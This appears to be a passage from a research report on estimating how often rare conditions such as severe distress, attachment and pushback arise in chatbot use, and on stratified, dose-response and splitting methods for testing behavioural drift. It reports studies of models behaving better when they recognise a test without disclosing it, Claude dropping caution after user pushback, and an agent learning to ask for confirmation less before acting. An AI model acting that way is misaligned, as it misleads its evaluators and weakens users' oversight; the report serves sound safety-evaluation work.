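*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) criticises Deployment Simulation for losing resolution as events become rarer. Williams and colleagues accept this limit, noting that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest *stratified sampling*, which means including more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and then weighting the results to correct for this. OpenAI's LASER tool uses classifiers and reasoning models to pick out conversations worth testing. Neither approach would help if a new product feature led to failures in situations that no past conversation resembles. Unlike uniform sampling, stratified sampling also requires a laboratory to work out which conversations are likely to cause trouble.

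## Why the figures differ and what can be reconciled

Published rates for the conditions that may cause drift range from 0.01% of messages to 29% of replies. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. Before using a rate to design a test, a laboratory has to know whether the rate describes the condition being tested and whether it can be converted to the unit used in the test.

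### The main rates

In the table below, the Claude rates for vulnerability and attachment come from Sharma and colleagues, the ChatGPT distress rates from OpenAI, and the rate of checking or challenging from Biswas and Lin. The last column gives a judgment of how well each rate estimates ordinary use of a general-purpose chatbot.

| Condition | Product | Period | Unit of count | Definition | Rate | Likely error |
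|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great length | Bing Chat | Feb 2023 | Conversations | 50 or more messages | about 1% | Too high (early testers) |
| Great length | WildChat | 2023–24 | Conversations | More than 10 turns | 3.7% | Too low |
| Great length | Donated ChatGPT histories | 2022–26 | Conversations | 100 or more turns | at most 3.5% | A ceiling, not an estimate |
| Emotional use | Claude.ai | Apr 2025 | Conversations | Personal exchange seeking advice, support or company | 2.9% | Unclear |
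| Emotional use | ChatGPT | 2024–25 | Messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Unclear |
| Severe vulnerability | Claude.ai | Dec 2025 | Conversations | Acute crisis, extreme isolation or danger | 0.30% | Probably too high |
| Severe attachment | Claude.ai | Dec 2025 | Conversations | Self-worth bound up with Claude | 0.08% | Unclear |
| Attachment | ChatGPT | Oct 2025 | Weekly users; messages | Potentially heightened attachment | 0.15%; 0.03% | Unclear |
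| Psychosis or mania | ChatGPT | Oct 2025 | Weekly users; messages | Possible signs of an emergency | 0.07%; 0.01% | Too high, if uncorrected |
| Suicide | ChatGPT | Oct 2025 | Weekly users | Explicit signs of planning or intent | 0.15% | Too high, if uncorrected |
| Suicide | ChatGPT | Oct 2025 | Messages | Any sign of suicidal thoughts | 0.05% | Unclear |
| Pushback | Claude.ai | Mar–Apr 2026 | Personal-advice conversations | User disputes Claude's assessment | 15–21% | Probably too high |
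| Checking or challenging | ShareChat and WildChat | 2023–25 | Replies to a checkable answer | User asks for support or disputes the answer | 28.7% | Too high for all replies |
| Deliberate attack | Claude.ai | Apr–May 2026 | Conversations | Friction caused mainly by adversarial intent | about 0.3% | Probably too low |

### Units and definitions

The rates for pushback and for checking or challenging look contradictory. The table shows pushback in a smaller share of conversations than of replies, but one would expect the opposite because a conversation can contain many replies.

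Much of the difference between the figures comes from their denominators. Biswas and Lin counted only user replies that engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation, about four per conversation. If each of these replies independently had a 28.7% chance of checking or challenging the answer, 74% of conversations with four such replies would contain at least one that did (1 − 0.713⁴).

These replies cluster in some conversations. Differences between conversations account for about 21% of the variation (the intraclass correlation). If each conversation has its own rate and those rates follow a beta distribution, a common assumption for this kind of data, the share of conversations with at least one such reply falls from 74% to about 63%.

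The 63% still leaves out conversations that ended after one answer, where the user had no chance to object. Single exchanges make up over 60% of WildChat, according to Jin and colleagues. If the same were true of conversations where people ask Claude for advice, about 25% of these conversations (40% × 63%) would contain checking or challenging, which is close to the 15–21% that Anthropic found.

Different definitions could explain the rest of the gap. Biswas and Lin count "What is your source?" as checking, while Anthropic's examples of pushback involve criticising Claude's assessment or adding one-sided detail. People seeking advice probably have longer conversations than the typical WildChat user. If so, definitions explain more of the gap than this calculation suggests.

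Sustained pressure is much rarer than a single objection. Biswas and Lin examined 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying replies. In the most contested tenth, users checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers. Those 1,885 conversations are about 2% of all conversations in the study. Most of this pressure is probably legitimate. For example, a programmer whose code keeps failing has good reason to challenge every answer.

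Definitions also limit what the figure for psychosis and mania covers. OpenAI's labelling guidelines include isolated delusions as a less severe sign, but the published 0.07% refers to possible emergencies. It may therefore omit someone otherwise well who has become convinced over weeks of conversation that they have discovered a new law of physics.

### Products, dates and exclusions

Conversation length varies greatly between products. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed transcripts donated by users of two companion apps, excluding very short ones and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity. The 98 remaining transcripts from Character.AI averaged 64 turns, with a median of 32. The 47 from Replika averaged 564 turns, though a few very long ones dominated the total. By comparison, the donated ChatGPT histories averaged six turns per conversation. Users chose which companion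 chats to share, and one transcript may cover many separate sittings, so the true difference could be smaller. Even so, conversation lengths on a general-purpose chatbot are a poor guide to those on a companion app.

Conditions can also differ between models in the same product. OpenAI reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the model a user picked may handle fewer of them than the service-wide rate implies, and the safer model may handle more. OpenAI also reminds users to take breaks during long sessions, which could shorten the longest conversations. A laboratory testing one model needs the rate for the conversations that model will handle.

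Rates also change over time. If a fixed proportion of ChatGPT's non-work messages were emotional, the growth in non-work use since July 2024 would have made emotional messages 1.4 times as common overall. OpenAI warns that its distress estimates may change significantly as its methods and users change, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

Exclusions can push a rate in either direction. If a study leaves out a share *e* of traffic, then

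overall rate = (1 − *e*) × rate in the sample + *e* × rate in the excluded traffic

Suppose a study excludes 20% of conversations and finds severe vulnerability in 0.30% of the rest. If the excluded conversations come from business accounts and none shows severe vulnerability, the overall rate is 0.24%. If they are private conversations and the rate among them is five times as high as in the sample, the overall rate is 0.54%.

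Both companies often leave out business accounts, which probably raises the measured rates of personal use. In its replay study, OpenAI left out Temporary Chats and people who opted out of training, which probably lowers the measured rates of emotional use. OpenAI's post on distress lists no exclusions, so the direction of any bias in those estimates is unknown.

### From conversations to users

The largest apparent disagreement is between the rates of severe distress in Claude and ChatGPT. If every Claude user has ten conversations a week, and each independently has a 1 in 300 chance of showing severe vulnerability, the share of users with at least one such conversation is

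1 − (299/300)^10 ≈ 3.3%

OpenAI's weekly rates are 0.07% for psychosis or mania and 0.15% for explicit suicidal planning or intent, about 47 and 22 times lower.

Independence is unrealistic, because someone in crisis on Monday may well still be in crisis on Tuesday. Clustering lowers the share of users affected:

share of users = (share of conversations × average conversations per user) / severe conversations per affected user

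| Severe conversations per affected user in a week | Share of users affected |
|---|---|
| 1 (close to independence) | 3.3% |
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.67% |
| 10 (every conversation) | 0.33% |
| 22 | 0.15% |
| 48 | 0.07% |

If everyone has ten conversations a week, clustering can reduce the share of users by a factor of ten at most, from 3.3% to 0.33%. That minimum is still 2.2 times OpenAI's figure for suicide and 4.8 times its figure for psychosis or mania. Those two groups together make up at most 0.22% of ChatGPT users, even if no one belongs to both. The minimum doesn't depend on the assumption of ten conversations. If everyone had four a week, complete clustering would still give 0.33%.

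Real clustering is probably weaker, since people in crisis also ask for recipes and help with work. OpenAI's figures imply that each flagged user sends roughly 3.7 flagged messages per week for psychosis or mania, and 5.1 for attachment. Even if each of those messages came from a different conversation, the same clustering on Claude would mean that 0.65–0.90% of its users show severe vulnerability, four to six times the share of users OpenAI flags for suicide risk.

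Heavy use could bring the share below 0.33%, but only if affected users had far more conversations than average. For the share to reach 0.15%, each of them would need to have 22 severe conversations a week. This seems unlikely even for the people in Moore and colleagues' study of harmed users. Those who supplied more than one conversation averaged 340 each, and the logs with dates all span at least 346 days. If the dated logs are typical, these users averaged at most about seven conversations a week, though some weeks were surely busier.

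Different definitions probably explain much of the remaining gap. Sharma and colleagues' severe category includes passive suicidal thoughts, domestic violence and extreme isolation, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. Most of the 31,222 conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe vulnerability contained no explicit sign of self-harm, and planning or discussion of methods was much rarer than passive suicidal thoughts.

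One can calculate how much work the definitions would have to do. If differences in definition explained the whole remaining gap, the share of severely vulnerable conversations that met OpenAI's suicide definition would be

0.15% × severe conversations per affected user / 3.3%

This gives about 4.5% if each affected user has one severe conversation a week, and 45% if all ten are severe. Between 55% and 95% of the severe conversations would therefore have to fall outside OpenAI's definition. That is plausible because Sharma and colleagues' category is broad, but classifier errors or differences between the services' users could explain part of the gap.

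The attachment figures are easier to reconcile. Severe attachment appears in about 1 in 1,200 Claude conversations. If each user has ten conversations a week, between 0.08% and 0.83% of users have at least one severe conversation that week. OpenAI's 0.15% falls within that range, and matching it would require an average of about 5.6 severe conversations a week per attached user. The figures agree only when OpenAI's category is compared with the severe level alone. Moderate and severe attachment together appear in 0.28% of Claude conversations, so at least 0.28% of users would be attached, nearly twice OpenAI's figure.

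Published data cannot show how strongly severe conversations cluster by person. Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations by the same person. The largest WildChat release does allow linking, through scrambled internet addresses, but there is little to link. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses after filtering, or about 1.4 per address over more than two years.

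The filter meant to remove shared networks also removed every address with more than 161 conversations. In total, it removed 0.17% of addresses but 21% of conversations, possibly including those of some very heavy individual users. Later WildChat data also contain many automated prompts built from templates, which would make it harder to measure how human conversations cluster.

### How often conditions coincide

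Most studies report length, distress and pressure separately, but drift may be most likely when they occur together. Suppose 1% of conversations are very long and 0.33% involve severe vulnerability. If the two are independent, the share with both is

1% × 0.33% = 0.0033%

The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 0.33%, the maximum if every severely vulnerable conversation is also very long. In a million conversations, that is at most 3,300, compared with 33 if the two conditions are independent. Adding a third condition widens the proportional gap. If 0.3% of conversations involve a deliberate attack, all three conditions would occur together in about one conversation in ten million under independence, while the maximum would be 0.3%, about 30,000 times as many.

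Anthropic could probably measure the overlap between length and vulnerability with its existing tools, since code can count the user's messages and a classifier already rates vulnerability. A chart in Anthropic's 2025 appendix on emotional use shows how often each type of emotional conversation also belonged to another type, and a similar table could include length. But Anthropic withholds any overlap between clusters that involves too few users, so the rarest combinations might be missing from its public data.

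The available evidence suggests that long conversations are more likely than shorter ones to be emotional. Sharma and colleagues' severe vulnerability clusters included very long conversations, and Anthropic found that very long conversations covered subjects such as trauma. In Moore and colleagues' logs, romantic messages preceded longer exchanges.

Long conversations would reveal distress more often even if distress did not make people talk for longer, because they offer more opportunities to disclose it. Suppose conversations average six turns and every turn has the same chance of revealing severe vulnerability. A rate of 0.33% per conversation then implies about 0.055% per turn, and about 5.4% of 100-turn conversations would reveal severe vulnerability. If 1% of conversations had 100 turns, 0.054% of all conversations would be both that long and reveal severe vulnerability, 16 times the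 figure under independence. Test design depends on how often length and distress coincide, not on which came first.

Some classifiers flag long conversations too readily, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge about their own, and these false alarms can make distress appear to overlap with long conversations when it doesn't. Many of the longest sessions may be programming sessions in which nobody mentions distress, which could reduce the overlap.

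Distress and pressure can also occur together. In one of Sharma and colleagues' clusters, users in acute suicidal crises refused to contact anyone else, often reacting angrily when Claude suggested a crisis line. These conversations ran from about 15 to more than 200 exchanges, so some were very long and combined acute distress with sustained pressure. In another cluster, with conversations of about 6 to 150 exchanges, Claude dropped its caution about pseudoscientific health claims after users pushed back.

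In a milder pattern, users repeatedly asked "are you sure?", sometimes for more than 200 exchanges. Biswas and Lin would count each question as checking, although the user may be seeking comfort more than evidence. The extra pushback in conversations about relationships is weaker evidence of the same overlap, because relationship advice isn't always emotional.

These clusters show that the combinations exist, but not how common they are. The study also screened out malicious users, so it gives no evidence of how often deliberate attacks overlap with distress.

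### Ranges a laboratory could use

The ranges below are judgements based on the published rates and the likely errors in them, not confidence intervals. They apply to consumer use of general-purpose chatbots.

| Condition | Unit of count | Range | Main reason for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional use, broadly defined | Messages or conversations | 2–3% | Includes calm requests and misses some distress |
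| Severe vulnerability | Conversations | 0.1–0.4% | Boundary between moderate and severe |
| Strong attachment to the chatbot | Conversations | 0.08–0.28% | Whether moderate cases count |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 0.1–0.2% | Unpublished classifier accuracy |
| Pushback against personal advice | Personal-advice conversations | 11–21% | Inconsistencies in the published rates |

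The lower end of the range for severe vulnerability allows for the possibility that more than half of the cases rated severe were actually moderate. The range for suicidal planning assumes that OpenAI's classifier wrongly flags no more than about 0.07% of users and catches around 80% of true cases. If it wrongly flags more users than that, the true rate could be below 0.1%.

For two conditions, the evidence supports only an upper limit. At most 3.5% of conversations in the donated ChatGPT histories had 100 or more turns, and the share in ordinary use is probably lower. Probably no more than about 0.1% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the true figure could be much lower because most of the flags might be false alarms.

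No published figure reliably measures how many conversations involve deliberate attacks, abuse of the model or a user expressing a delusion, so there is no defensible range for any of these. There is also none for conditions that build up across several conversations, because none of the large usage studies measured them.

The rates for individual conditions only set limits on how often those conditions occur together. With the example rates, between zero and 0.33% of conversations could both be very long and involve severe vulnerability. Assuming an equal chance per turn gives 0.054%, which a laboratory could use as a starting assumption until a company publishes the actual overlap.

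## Using base rates to oversample rare conversations in a test

Roughly 0.33% of conversations in Anthropic's data involve a severely vulnerable user. At that rate, a random test of 2,000 conversations will contain about seven of them, too few to measure how often the model drifts. With stratified sampling, a laboratory includes more of these conversations and then uses the base rate to correct for the oversampling.

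### Strata and weights

The laboratory divides traffic into *strata*, groups of conversations that do not overlap and together cover everything. It runs a random sample from each stratum and measures how often the model fails there. The overall rate is

overall failure rate = sum, over all strata, of (real share of traffic × measured failure rate)

This is the same as giving each test conversation a weight:

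weight = real share of traffic / share of the test

Suppose severely vulnerable users make up 10% of a test of 2,000 conversations. The failure rates below are invented.

| Stratum | Real share | Test conversations | Weight | Failure rate | Expected failures in the test | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely vulnerable user | 0.33% | 200 | 0.033 | 5% | 10 | 0.0165% |
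| All other conversations | 99.67% | 1,800 | 1.107 | 0.05% | 0.9 | 0.0498% |

The contributions add up to an overall failure rate of about 0.066%, or one in 1,500 conversations. Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.545%, about eight times too high.

Weights can correct for how many conversations a test takes from each stratum, but not for a biased choice of conversations within a stratum. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that keep a memory of past tasks. They built one set of test inputs from harmless requests that had already led to a violation in a pilot run, and they warn that the results do not show how common violations would be in deployment. Nobody knows what share of real requests would pass that filter, so no weight could correct for it. Alcobaça and colleagues advise recording the mix of scenarios in a simulation and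 keeping targeted tests separate from those meant to resemble real traffic.

The classifier that sorts conversations into strata doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the laboratory uses it both to measure each stratum's share of real traffic and to pick the test conversations. False alarms then count toward the vulnerable stratum in both steps, and missed cases get their proper weight among the other conversations. Its errors make the test less efficient but don't bias it. The test becomes biased if the laboratory writes its own examples of truly severe cases but weights them by the share of traffic that a classifier flags. If 60% of the flags are false alarms, those examples count for two and a half times their true share.

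When conditions overlap, each combination needs its own stratum. Under the equal-chance assumption used earlier, 0.054% of conversations would be both very long and severely vulnerable, 0.276% would be only severely vulnerable, and 0.946% would be only very long. The weight for the combined stratum is the least certain of the three because no company has published how often the two conditions overlap.

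### If the base rate is wrong

In the example, suppose the true share of severely vulnerable conversations is a third of the assumed 0.33%, or three times as high:

| True share | True overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.11% | 0.055% |
| 0.33% | 0.066% |
| 0.99% | 0.099% |

A threefold error in the base rate of the rare conversations changes the overall failure rate by at most half, because the other conversations account for three quarters of the failures. If the other conversations never led to failure, the overall rate would also be wrong by a factor of three. The range suggested earlier for severe vulnerability, 0.1% to 0.4%, gives an overall failure rate between 0.055% and 0.070%.

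The failure rate within each stratum does not depend on the stratum's base rate. If a laboratory publishes the failure rate for each stratum separately, others can recalculate the overall failure rate when better usage data appear, or for a service with different users.

### When oversampling lowers the variance

Oversampling always gives a better estimate for the rare stratum itself. With 200 vulnerable conversations instead of seven, the standard error of their failure rate (the typical size of its random error) falls from about 8.5 percentage points to 1.5. The effect on the overall rate depends on this formula:

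variance = sum, over all strata, of (real share)² × *f*(1 − *f*) / *n*

Here *f* is a stratum's failure rate and *n* is its number of test conversations. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.053 percentage points in the example, compared with 0.058 for a random sample of the same size. Both are nearly as large as the rate being estimated.

The improvement is small because most of the uncertainty comes from the other 1,800 conversations, in which the laboratory expects only 0.9 failures. In about 41% of such tests, those 1,800 conversations would contain no failures, and the estimate would be around 0.017%, a quarter of the true rate.

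For a test of fixed size, the overall estimate has the lowest variance when each stratum's share of the test is proportional to its share of real conversations × √(*f*(1 − *f*)). That would put about 3% of the test, or 63 conversations, in the vulnerable stratum. If that stratum makes up more than about 25% of the test, the overall estimate is less precise than one from a random sample of the same size.

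Oversampling helps much more when failures are concentrated in the rare stratum. If the failure rate elsewhere were 0.0005% instead of 0.05%, using 200 vulnerable conversations would cut the variance by a factor of 16. If both strata had the same failure rate, oversampling would raise the variance by about 10%, because it would take 200 conversations away from the stratum that makes up nearly all traffic.

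A lab doesn't know these failure rates in advance, but it can adjust the mix of test cases as results come in. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that sends more tests to strata where failures have been common or the rate is still uncertain. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that estimates can become unstable when inaccurate risk scores guide the sampling and some weights become extreme. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) guards against this by mixing in cases from the real distribution. If at least half of a test is a random sample of traffic, no weight can exceed 2.

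Oversampling finds rare conversations, but a model may also fail by giving a rare reply to a common conversation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74%. To estimate the probability of rare harmful replies efficiently, they sampled from a version of the model altered to be less safe and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The resulting estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

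Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A stratum of 200 different conversations is therefore more informative than a stratum of ten conversations run 20 times each.

### Why weights fail when a system remembers

These corrections assume that one test conversation doesn't affect the next. In a system with memory or continual learning, an extra trigger can change how the system behaves in later tests.

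Suppose an assistant has 20 conversations with one user, and the laboratory raises the chance of a crisis in each from 0.33% to 10%. The assistant will then see two crises on average instead of 0.07. If the user asks for a recipe in the last conversation, the assistant may answer with notes from earlier crises in its memory. Giving that conversation the standard weight for one without a crisis, 1.107, would treat the assistant's behaviour as typical of ordinary use, although it has seen about 30 times as many crises as usual.

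A pause or a fresh context does not necessarily undo drift. Some coding agents compress a session into a summary when it grows too long. Ding and colleagues examined 169 of these compressions and found that, on average, they neither removed nor increased the shift in the model's character.

The laboratory therefore has to weight the whole history by the probability of that sequence in real use divided by its probability in the test. If conversations are independent, this is the product of their individual weights. Five crises alone contribute

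0.033 × 0.033 × 0.033 × 0.033 × 0.033 ≈ 0.00000004

A history with five crises would barely affect the estimate, even if it were the only one in which the assistant drifted. Histories without any crisis would make up only 12% of the test but carry 94% of the total weight, so the estimate would leave out nearly everything the laboratory learned from the many crises it included in the test.

Longer histories make this worse. A standard approximation, the *effective sample size*, converts a weighted sample into the number of unweighted cases that would be equally informative:

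effective sample size ≈ number of histories / (average squared weight)

With the weights above, the average squared weight is about 1.104 for one conversation. For a whole history, it is 1.104 raised to the number of conversations, which is about 7 for 20 conversations and nearly 20,000 for 100. A test of 2,000 histories, each 100 conversations long, would therefore have an effective sample size of about a tenth of one ordinary history.

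*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name in reinforcement learning, where researchers use records of one decision-making program to predict how another would perform. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with their length, even with a common method that rescales the weights to stabilize them. The same problem affects Angell and colleagues' technique when replies are long. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reply's weight is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between two models accumulate.

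### Whole histories and the spread across users

Multiplying the weights also wrongly treats crises as independent. The comparison of Claude and ChatGPT showed that they probably cluster in particular people, so five crises in one person's month could be far more common than the product indicates.

A laboratory can avoid the multiplication by sampling users instead of conversations. It keeps each user's history intact, groups users by how often triggers appear in their conversations, and gives each history one weight. This matters most for an assistant that serves a single person. Most people bring almost no triggers while a few bring them daily, so the average across users doesn't describe the person that assistant serves.

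In this invented example, everyone has 40 conversations a month:

| Crisis conversations in the month | Share of users | Chance that the assistant has drifted by the end | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.01% | 0.010% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1% | 0.017% |
| 33 | 0.3% | 40% | 0.120% |

As in the earlier example, 0.33% of conversations are crises. But 0.3% of users account for over 80% of the drift, and the overall rate is about 0.15% of assistants. If the laboratory scattered crises at random over all conversations, 88% of simulated users would have none in a month, and fewer than one in a million would have five. The laboratory would then learn nothing about the people at greatest risk, even from a very large test.

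If the laboratory instead runs 100 histories from each group, a history with 33 crises has a weight of 0.009 (0.3% divided by one third). Multiplying 33 weights of 0.033 would give a number with 48 zeros after the decimal point.

The real shares are hard to find. Phang and colleagues recommend studying specific groups of users as well as platform-wide averages, but their data do not count crises per user. The histories that Moore and colleagues collected are extreme cases, so they cannot supply the shares either. A company could calculate the shares by linking its existing labels to accounts, then publish only the counts.

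Simulated histories are already available. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a test of what assistants remember, generated 155 sessions for each invented user over a week, 615 over a month and 1,991 over a quarter. Some sessions leave the stored memories unchanged, as many everyday conversations would. But with ten invented users for each period, the test would probably miss a group that makes up 0.3% of the population, unless the researchers deliberately included someone from that group.

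Grouping users by obvious triggers can also miss the cause of drift. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026), an agent learned from repeated routine requests, not from any single message, to ask for confirmation less often before acting, and it saved this habit to its memory file. A laboratory should therefore include some randomly chosen conversation histories as well as those selected for crises or pressure.

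### Measuring drift at different doses

Another approach is to give the system a known amount of exposure, measure its behaviour, and repeat with other amounts. In this *dose-response* design, the dose might be the number of crises in an assistant's memory or the share of harmful examples in its training. The laboratory can choose doses freely because it brings in the base rate only at the end:

overall drift = sum, over all doses, of (share of users with that dose × drift at that dose)

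The calculation behind the user table has this form. If new data show that twice as many people encounter triggers daily, the laboratory can change the shares without rerunning the test.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used such a design to test memory. They built an office assistant's memory from the first 200 tasks in a series, then the first 400, and so on, and gave each version the same 40 test inputs. They counted an unsafe response as a violation only if the assistant responded safely to the same input without memory and the unsafe content came from what it had stored. As the memory covered more tasks of invented office work, the violation rate rose to about 30–50% for systems that searched widely through old material, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for one that favoured recent material. These rates apply to the chosen inputs, not to everyday use.

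The fixed inputs and the memory-free comparison were necessary. In a trial on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated over time even for an agent with no memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute this to the emails, which became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Without the comparison, they could have mistaken the effect of the emails for a change in the agent.

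The test questions must not add to the model's exposure to the conditions being tested. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests whether personal agents remember how users like to be treated, runs each question from a saved copy of the system and writes nothing back to memory.

One dose is not enough, because the response may be far from a straight line. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. The test then measured how often the model turned down resources or powers that it did not need. These are the changes relative to a version trained only on correct answers, in percentage points:

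| Harmful share of training data | With reasoning before answers | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A laboratory that tested only the 75% dose with reasoning on would have found no detectable drift, but the same model showed a large change with reasoning off. How the dose reaches the model also matters. With reasoning on, Kaplan found little or no drift after placing 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt instead of the training data. A dose curve for continual learning may therefore be a poor guide to an assistant that only stores notes, and vice versa.

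Drift can also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) finds that a model's departure from its reference behaviour tends to fluctuate around a limit instead of growing with every turn. In that case, a straight line drawn from a very high dose down to a realistic one could understate drift at low doses. If there is a threshold, like the one in Kaplan's reasoning results, the same line would overstate it.

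*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulated 810 mental-health conversations and found that concerning replies generally increased with conversation length. But the conversations followed four patterns: almost no escalation, a gradual rise, an early rise that persisted, and a rise followed by recovery. The pattern depended on the simulated user's profile, so a laboratory needs to plot concerning replies against length separately for different kinds of users, because an average curve can hide these differences.

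### Copying runs that have begun to drift

Even at a realistic dose, drift may be too rare to observe. *Multilevel splitting*, a method from rare-event simulation, spends more computation on runs that have moved towards the event without adding triggers. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes the basic procedure for communication networks. Applied to drift, it would work as follows:

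1. Choose a score for how far a run has drifted, and set several levels between normal behaviour and serious drift.
2. Start many runs with triggers at their natural frequency, and save the complete state of any run that reaches the first level.
3. Copy the saved runs and continue each copy with fresh randomness until it reaches the next level or ends.
4. Repeat until some runs reach the last level, then multiply the shares that succeeded at each stage.

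If a tenth of the runs reach each of five levels, the probability of serious drift is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

With 100 runs per stage, the laboratory would need 500 partial runs, and about ten would succeed at each stage. Ordinary simulation would take 100,000 complete runs to produce one case on average.

Multiplying these shares is harmless, unlike multiplying weights, because the laboratory can measure each share well. Copying also keeps the system's experience realistic, because a run that reaches the last level contains only triggers that its simulated user would naturally produce.

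A saved state must include everything that affects what happens next. For an assistant with memory, that means the conversation, the stored notes, the simulated user and any files or tools. For a system that keeps learning, it also includes the updated model. Many final runs may descend from the same early run, so 100 instances of drift could all come from one unlucky start. Repeating the entire procedure would show how much the estimate varies.

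*Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), a study of financial pricing, describes a variant of multilevel splitting that repeatedly replaces the lowest-scoring runs with copies of higher-scoring ones, instead of fixing the levels in advance.

Both versions depend on a score that predicts what will happen later. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* tested a related method on toxic stories, which had a probability of about 0.00124%. When a random score guided the copying, 91% of attempts produced an estimate of zero, and the method was less efficient than ordinary sampling. It also did worse than ordinary sampling when the score was the unfinished story's toxicity throughout. Using the model's internal activations early on and toxicity later made it at most about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

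Yang and colleagues explain why good scores are hard to find. The ideal score is the probability that a run will end in the event, but calculating it means solving the original problem. Training a model to predict the event requires examples of it, which are scarce.

Drift is easier to oversample than all-or-nothing events such as deleting a database, because it comes in degrees. The Assistant Axis, for example, could provide a score for how far a model has drifted. But a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message, so many copied runs might return to normal on the next turn. For a system with memory, a score based on what it has stored may predict lasting drift better.

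### Whether the test looks artificial

A model may recognize that a test full of crises is a test, and behave better as a result. Asking the model whether it noticed is not enough. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy report, cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Oversampling does not reveal the test to a model without memory, because the model processes one conversation at a time and cannot detect that a tenth of the others also involve a crisis. Only the content of each conversation can look artificial, and a laboratory can address that by using prefixes from real conversations. Replayed ChatGPT traffic looked no more like a test than ordinary traffic did. Williams and colleagues report that the model recognised conventional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style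 questions.

Using real conversation prefixes solves less of the problem when an assistant has memory. If a laboratory joins crises from 20 strangers into one history, each conversation may look real, but the stored notes will describe a person who could not exist. The laboratory could avoid this by using whole histories from people who encounter triggers daily, with their consent and strong privacy protection.

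When a test has to extend a conversation beyond the real data, the laboratory can check whether the added part is less convincing. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) extends real agent sessions and has a judging model compare each extended session with a different real one. It checks whether the extended sessions pass for real as often as the originals. A third of the real comparison sessions contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't reveal which session is the test.

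The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two things that could reveal a test to the model, the task and the software environment. It runs both real tasks and test scenarios in two test environments, which can show whether the task or the environment makes the model suspicious. A laboratory could check oversampling in a similar way by asking the same final question after a natural conversation history and after one with extra crises. Matching answers would still be ambiguous, because a suspicious model might behave better, which could cancel out the drift caused by the crises.
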